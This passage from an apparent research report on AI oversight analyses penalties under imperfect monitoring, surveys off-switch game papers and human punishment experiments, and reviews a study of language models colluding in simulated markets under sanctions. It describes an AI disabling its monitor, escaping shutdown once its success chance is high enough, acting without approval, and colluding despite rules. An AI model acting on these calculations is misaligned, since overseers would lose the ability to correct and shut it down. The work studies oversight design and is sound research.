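The system may also prevent a penalty from being carried out. If every alarm led to shutdown, even a system that always complies would gain 5.5 periods' worth of operation by disabling the monitor, because a false alarm could otherwise end its deployment. If every alarm led to a six-period restriction instead, it would gain only 1.8 periods' worth.

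The two penalties differ more once an alarm has sounded. A system facing certain shutdown loses nothing by trying to escape, so even a slim chance of success is worth taking. A system facing a six-period restriction still has a future worth 0.668. Suppose a failed escape leads to permanent shutdown and a successful one to uninterrupted operation, worth 1. The system then gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 67 percent. If escape would also let it deviate in every period, the threshold falls to 22 percent. The temporary restriction therefore weakens the incentive to resist but does not remove it.

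*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a system that wants exactly what its overseer wants may have reason to avoid the off switch. In the paper's model, an AI assistant can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, and the assistant and the person each know something the other doesn't.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the deletion code fits. The four combinations are equally likely:

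| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. No other policy does as well, so under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

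Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often.

In a false alarm, the overseer knows less than the system, which knows that it complied. If the system shared the overseer's goals, overriding the mistaken shutdown would give both sides 14.5 more periods of operation. But the overseer cannot distinguish this from an override by a system that had deviated. The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out how an override would affect later trust.

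*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated decisions. At each step, the AI agent either acts on its own or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees. The human can correct the agent only at steps where the agent asks and the human oversees. A correction may replace the proposed action or shut the agent down.

The first theorem assumes that asking is a burden and that a single shared function tracks what each side gains by changing its own behaviour. Under those conditions, if the agent benefits from acting on its own more often, the change cannot make the human worse off. The second theorem gives both sides a shared reward that penalizes safety violations and oversight. One of the safe pairs of policies then needs the least oversight, and neither side gains by switching from it to another safe policy. In a simulated grid with lava, an agent and an overseer that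 learned independently reached the goal with no safety violations, although the overseer's corrections were just random moves that avoided the lava.

Neither model includes punishment. Shutdown prevents a bad action and never penalizes an earlier one, so the theorems do not establish that an agent would keep asking if a question could lead to a wrongful penalty. If each question carried the running example's 2 percent risk of a false alarm, asking one would reduce the system's operation by an average of about 0.3 periods under permanent shutdown and about 0.1 under the six-period restriction.

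### Letting software impose the penalty

An overseer could make its threat credible by having software impose the penalty, with no way for anyone to stop it. In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, both sides gain from such a commitment, because a government that can punish for longer can punish less often. The gain is small in the running example, where a six-period restriction already achieves 0.909 out of a possible 0.917. The gain would be larger for an overseer that wanted to reserve very heavy penalties for the strongest evidence.

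Weaker forms of commitment are less reliable. Duffy and Heinemann (2018) tested several substitutes in a laboratory experiment on monetary policy, and none came close to the welfare that real commitment achieved. The benefits of non-binding announcements seemed to fade as participants gained experience. A reputation for strictness may not last either. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* proves that a player cannot keep a reputation for non-credible behaviour indefinitely when others observe the player's actions imperfectly. An overseer can reduce this problem by making every penalty visible, so that the system never mistakes a pardon for a missed alarm.

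Automatic enforcement carries out mistaken penalties as reliably as deserved ones. If a fault made the monitor flag every action, automatic enforcement would permanently shut down every monitored system before anyone could intervene. Temporary restrictions triggered by the same fault would eventually end.

Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, design a contract that allows some renegotiation but achieves the same outcome as full commitment. It gives the agent information that stays private during renegotiation and becomes verifiable when the contract takes effect. But the result concerns a single contract, and an overseer without an outside enforcer could not simply copy it.

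A more practical compromise is to let people cancel a penalty after reviewing the evidence. Whether this weakens deterrence depends on whom the reviewers clear:

| Review after an alarm | Chance of a penalty after compliance | Chance of a penalty after deviation | Loss per penalty needed to deter g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50% | 0.219 |
| Clears 95% of compliant systems and 5% of deviating ones | 0.1% | 47.5% | 0.222 |
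| Pardons half of all systems without looking | 1% | 25% | 0.439 |
| Clears 95% of both | 0.1% | 2.5% | 4.39 |

A good review spares nearly all the innocent systems and barely changes the penalty needed for deterrence. Pardons that ignore the evidence double that penalty, so they don't reduce the average loss to innocent systems. In the last row, deterrence is impossible because a system can never lose more than 1. Reviewers could easily cause this by clearing every system on the grounds that the rule works and alarms are usually false.

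Reviewers should therefore judge what happened in the particular case, and they should not be the people who lose revenue while the system is idle. Software can start the restriction at once and end it on a fixed date, or earlier only if the review finds evidence of a false alarm. Waiting for the review is also a deterrent. If every review takes five periods, an alarm lowers the system's value by 0.208, most of the 0.219 needed for deterrence. An overseer who is unsure about the system also has a separate reason to wait for the result.

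## What experiments with people and language models show

The calculations so far assume that each side weighs gains and losses according to the model. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play repeated games in which information about the other players is sometimes wrong. The participants had to decide whether to punish bad behaviour that might not have happened, as an overseer must after an alarm.

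### Waiting for more than one defection

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, either player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8, and players could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Two people who always tried to cooperate would have a 12 percent chance of getting through eight rounds without a reversal.

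In this report's terms, the false-alarm rate was 12.5 percent and the likelihood ratio was 7. The researchers set the gain from deviating at 2, 1, 2/3 or 1/3 times the payoff from a round of mutual cooperation. At a gain of 2, no equilibrium supports cooperation, and participants cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. At the smaller gains, some equilibria do support it, and participants cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds.

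At the smallest gain, the researchers also varied the error rate:

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were much more lenient when a defection could be a mistake, and many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was one. Simple kindness does not seem to explain this, because participants who gave away more money in a separate game were no more likely to be lenient.

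To find out whether leniency paid, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people had used and simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix. The table shows the expected points for five of them:

| Strategy | Gain of 2 | Gain of 1 | Gain of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger: stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 23.99 |
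| Tit-for-tat: punish each defection for one round | 2.40 | 8.71 | 29.01 |
| Lenient grim trigger: stop for good after three consecutive rounds with a defection | 1.79 | 9.02 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-two-tats: punish for one round after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 29.67 |

At the smallest gain, the grim trigger earned 19 percent less than tit-for-two-tats. Either waiting for more evidence or limiting the punishment alone recovered most of this loss, and doing both added little. At a gain of 2, leniency lowered earnings because so many other players were defecting anyway. Leniency raises earnings when most other players are trying to cooperate, and an overseer may not know whether its AI systems are.

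Tit-for-two-tats also never punishes a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation, a weakness the participants hardly exploited. When the gain was smallest, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than anyone using the strategies people chose. An AI system that can calculate its best response might find such a plan, just as it would exploit too small a penalty for a first strike.

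Some people barely responded to incentives. At the smaller gains, between 9 and 16 percent of participants defected in more than 85 percent of rounds, although other strategies would have earned more. Meeting a cooperative partner did not make them more cooperative in the next game. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a successful one in 2016.

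### How much cooperation survives as signals get worse

In those games, the computer reversed players' actual moves, so an accidental defection hurt the partner. A monitor's false alarm is only a mistake about what happened. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) studied this second kind of error with 240 students in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*.

Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma that continued with probability 0.9 after each round. They saw a number instead of each other's choices. The number averaged 20 if both cooperated and 18 if one defected, and the researchers added random noise of different sizes to it. Participants learned their earnings only when the game ended, so they could not infer their partner's choices from their payoffs.

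A defection gained a player 1/3 of a round of mutual cooperation. The strongest evidence of defection was a very low number, and its likelihood ratio fell as the noise increased. The formula for the least that false alarms can cost, g/(L − 1), gives exactly the maximum that Aoyagi and Fréchette derived for symmetric equilibria of their game. In the table, 0 percent means constant mutual defection and 100 percent means constant mutual cooperation:

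| Noise | Highest likelihood ratio | Best possible in theory | What participants achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100% | 85% |
| Low | 7.4 | 95% | 77% |
| Medium | 1.65 | 49% | 70% |
| High | 1.22 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal at all | 1 | 0% | 27% |

Participants earned less as the noise increased, as the theory predicts, but the decline was much gentler than predicted. With medium and high noise, they earned more than any symmetric equilibrium allows.

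In a further version, participants met a new partner every round, so nobody could punish anybody, and they still achieved 42 percent. People evidently bring some willingness to cooperate into the laboratory, so the results do not show that weak alarms deter better than the formula implies. An overseer cannot assume the same willingness in an AI system. Participants also moved towards the theory with experience. Their earnings rose over the session where an equilibrium could support cooperation and fell where none could.

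Few people seem to have used a grim trigger. In most versions, their choices best fit a simpler rule, which was to cooperate if the latest number was above a cutoff and defect otherwise. Punishment under this rule ends as soon as the number is above the cutoff again, so it resembles a short restriction that the overseer lifts after the next clean check.

### When an alarm proves guilt

In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested whether removing false alarms would increase cooperation. They analysed data from 136 participants in a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.8. Each round produced a public signal about each player's choice that was wrong 20 percent of the time.

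In one version, the errors in the two signals were independent. In the other, the signals always matched if the players had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that exactly one player had defected. Used as an alarm, a mismatch gives no false alarms when both players cooperate, and it catches 68 percent of one-sided defections. In theory, this alarm makes full cooperation possible, while no cooperative equilibrium exists with independent errors.

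Cooperation was nevertheless nearly the same in both versions, at 78 percent with the conclusive alarm and 79 percent without it. Many participants understood the alarm, since an estimated 56 percent used strategies that depended on mismatches. But most of these people permanently stopped cooperating after the first mismatch. With independent errors, an estimated 76 percent of participants always cooperated.

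The difference was clearest among people who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves. In the next round, 79 percent of them cooperated again when errors were independent, but only 33 percent did when the alarm was conclusive. In the conclusive-alarm version, two bad signals suggested a shared error, and 71 percent of people who had cooperated did so again after seeing them.

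The better alarm exposed defectors, but the permanent punishments that followed destroyed about as much cooperation as the alarm could have saved. An overseer who improves its monitor and also switches to permanent shutdown could get a similar result if some of its systems would deviate anyway. But the experiment may understate the usual benefit of a better alarm. Partners chatted for two minutes before each game, which may have made them unusually forgiving. The chance that a game would continue was also only slightly too low to support a cooperative equilibrium when errors were independent.

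### Moderate punishment can be worse than none

In a prisoner's dilemma, people punish by defecting, which benefits them in the short run, but an overseer loses by restricting a useful system. Public-goods experiments are closer to oversight in this respect because participants pay to punish.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, put 339 students into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, each participant received 20 tokens and either kept them all or contributed them all to the group. Each contribution gave every member, including the contributor, 10 tokens, so each participant would earn 30 tokens if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

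In half of the treatments, the public record wrongly listed a contributor as a non-contributor 10 percent of the time. Non-contributors always had a correct record. Participants could then spend tokens to punish each other. Each token spent took 3 from the target under standard punishment and 6 under strong punishment. The averages per round were:

| | No punishment | Standard punishment | Strong punishment |
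|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, with errors | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Earnings before punishment, with errors | 22.0 | 24.8 | 28.0 |
| Tokens lost to punishment, with errors | 0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Net earnings, with errors | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Net earnings, without errors | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |

Harsher punishment went with higher earnings when records were accurate. When records could be wrong, standard punishment left participants with less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Strong punishment then did about as well as no punishment. The gap between standard punishment and none was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages, so it is less certain that standard punishment does harm than it appears from the table.

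The incentive condition helps to explain the pattern. A participant who kept the tokens gained 10 tokens. When the records contained errors, a bad record drew a penalty of about 6.7 tokens under standard punishment and 10 under strong punishment. But people with clean records also received some punishment, and contributors sometimes got a bad record. Keeping the tokens therefore raised the expected penalty by only about 5 tokens under standard punishment and 7.6 under strong punishment. Neither was enough to deter a purely selfish participant on average, but strong punishment came much closer, and participants had to use it less often.

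This is a problem for graduated sanctions, because a first penalty that is too mild to deter can destroy value and achieve little. The two-strike rule in the running example avoids the problem only because the threat of shutdown makes the first alarm worth avoiding. In the experiment, however, nobody announced a schedule of penalties in advance, and each participant decided separately whom to punish.

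Punished contributors were also less likely to contribute in the next round, an effect that the model leaves out. The effect was weaker but still present when their record had been wrong, perhaps because they understood the mistake. Ostrom suspected that heavy fines could similarly make farmers resentful. Whether a mistaken penalty could make an AI system less compliant probably depends on how the system learns from penalties.

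In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni used another public-goods game but varied the noise in players' information rather than the severity of punishment. According to Ambrus and Greiner, the study also found that punishment can reduce welfare when information is noisy. But its games were shorter, and in short games the gains from punishment may not cover its cost even when information is perfect.

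In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) had groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. Groups cooperated more and earned more than when individuals punished on their own, even with imperfect monitoring. Requiring several reviewers to agree before an overseer imposes a penalty might have a similar benefit.

People also care about whether an authority punishes the right targets. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let participants choose between groups with different ways of punishing. How popular a central authority was depended on the combination of how well it could observe contributions and whether cooperative members were safe from punishment.

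### The chance of punishment and its size

Most of these experiments involve equals who watch each other. The experiment in Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* is closer to oversight. One person could take money from another, and a third person used uncertain evidence to decide whether to punish.

The third parties punished more often when the evidence was better, but the size of the sanction did not affect how often they did so. This casts some doubt on the idea that an overseer would demand much stronger evidence before imposing a heavier penalty, although a laboratory fine is much less severe than the permanent loss of a valuable system.

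Potential offenders responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size. In the running example, by contrast, a 24 percent chance of permanent shutdown deters exactly as well as a 5.3-period restriction imposed with certainty. If AI systems responded as these participants did, the shutdown lottery would deter less than the formula implies, and the overseer should prefer the restriction. It is far from clear that they would, because a system trained to maximize expected reward might weigh probability and size much as in the model.

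### How far the games resemble oversight

The stakes in these experiments were small. Fudenberg and colleagues' participants earned 22 dollars on average, and Bao and colleagues' participants earned under 19 euros. A person may tolerate losing a few cents to a possible cheat but be much less tolerant of an AI system that could do serious damage. The laboratory evidence for leniency therefore applies best to minor violations.

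The prisoner's dilemmas were also short, usually ending within about ten rounds, which is too soon to test a 20-period probation or a rule that allows dozens of alarms. The public-goods games lasted longer, but participants knew they would end after round 50.

The error rates in the games with simple errors, between about 6 and 20 percent, were far higher than the 0.4 percent that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier. At 0.4 percent, an overseer would have less reason to dismiss a first alarm as a probable mistake, unless it already believed violations were very rare.

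The roles in most of these games also differ from those in AI oversight. Each player could both misbehave and punish, as in Embrey and colleagues' joint projects, whereas an overseer has much more power than the system it watches. The overseer can publish its rules in advance and investigate, and the system usually cannot punish it in return.

### Do language models respond to sanctions?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their four-step ladder of sanctions on language models. In each simulated market, models ran two firms that made the same two products. Every round, the models chose how much of each product to make, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. The models could not talk to each other, but they could still collude by each specializing in one product.

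The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, fast models from 2025. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which made six pairings. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes:

- **No rules.** The prompt did not mention regulation.
- **Written rules.** The prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricted output, and warned that someone might monitor decisions.
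- **Enforced sanctions.** A program enforced the ladder, with fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit and a minimum fine of 200 dollars.

The researchers scored collusion from 0 for no evidence to 4 for severe:

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

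Sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and by 1.21 compared with written rules, both large effects. The score fell in all six pairings. Written rules had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with them than without.

The institution mostly used its milder sanctions, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The program rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. The models also met the requirements for graduated sanctions, because each prompt told them their current status and they kept notes from round to round.

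It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement. Under the sanctions regime, each prompt also included a notice with advice such as "Diversify across commodities" and a count of the clean rounds still needed for relief. Diversifying lowers the collusion score. The general ban on specialization in the written rules was not enough, but specific, repeated advice might have worked without any fine. Both firms also received the same kind of notice, which could have helped them change their behavior together.

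The measure of success has a similar weakness. The program that imposed sanctions and the researchers who scored the results both relied mainly on specialization and market concentration. A firm could do well on these measures by spreading its production more evenly without competing much harder. Total profits were 16 percent lower than with no rules, which is consistent with more competition, but the fines also reduced profits.

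The study did not vary the false-alarm rate or report one. The researchers set the program's thresholds to keep false alarms rare, but firms with different costs have an innocent reason to specialize somewhat. Of the 90 runs with sanctions, 81 included at least one warning, fine or suspension, and 43 ended with only mild signs of collusion, so at least 34 runs had both. In some of these, the sanctions may have stopped collusion early, and in others they may have fallen on firms that were competing normally, but the published totals do not separate the two.

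A better-controlled market experiment would keep the notices identical and vary only whether the fines reduced a firm's profit. It could then add false alarms at known rates. A model that responds to incentives should collude more as false alarms become common, because competing honestly would no longer protect it from fines. A model that only follows the advice in the notices should instead diversify further after every false alarm.
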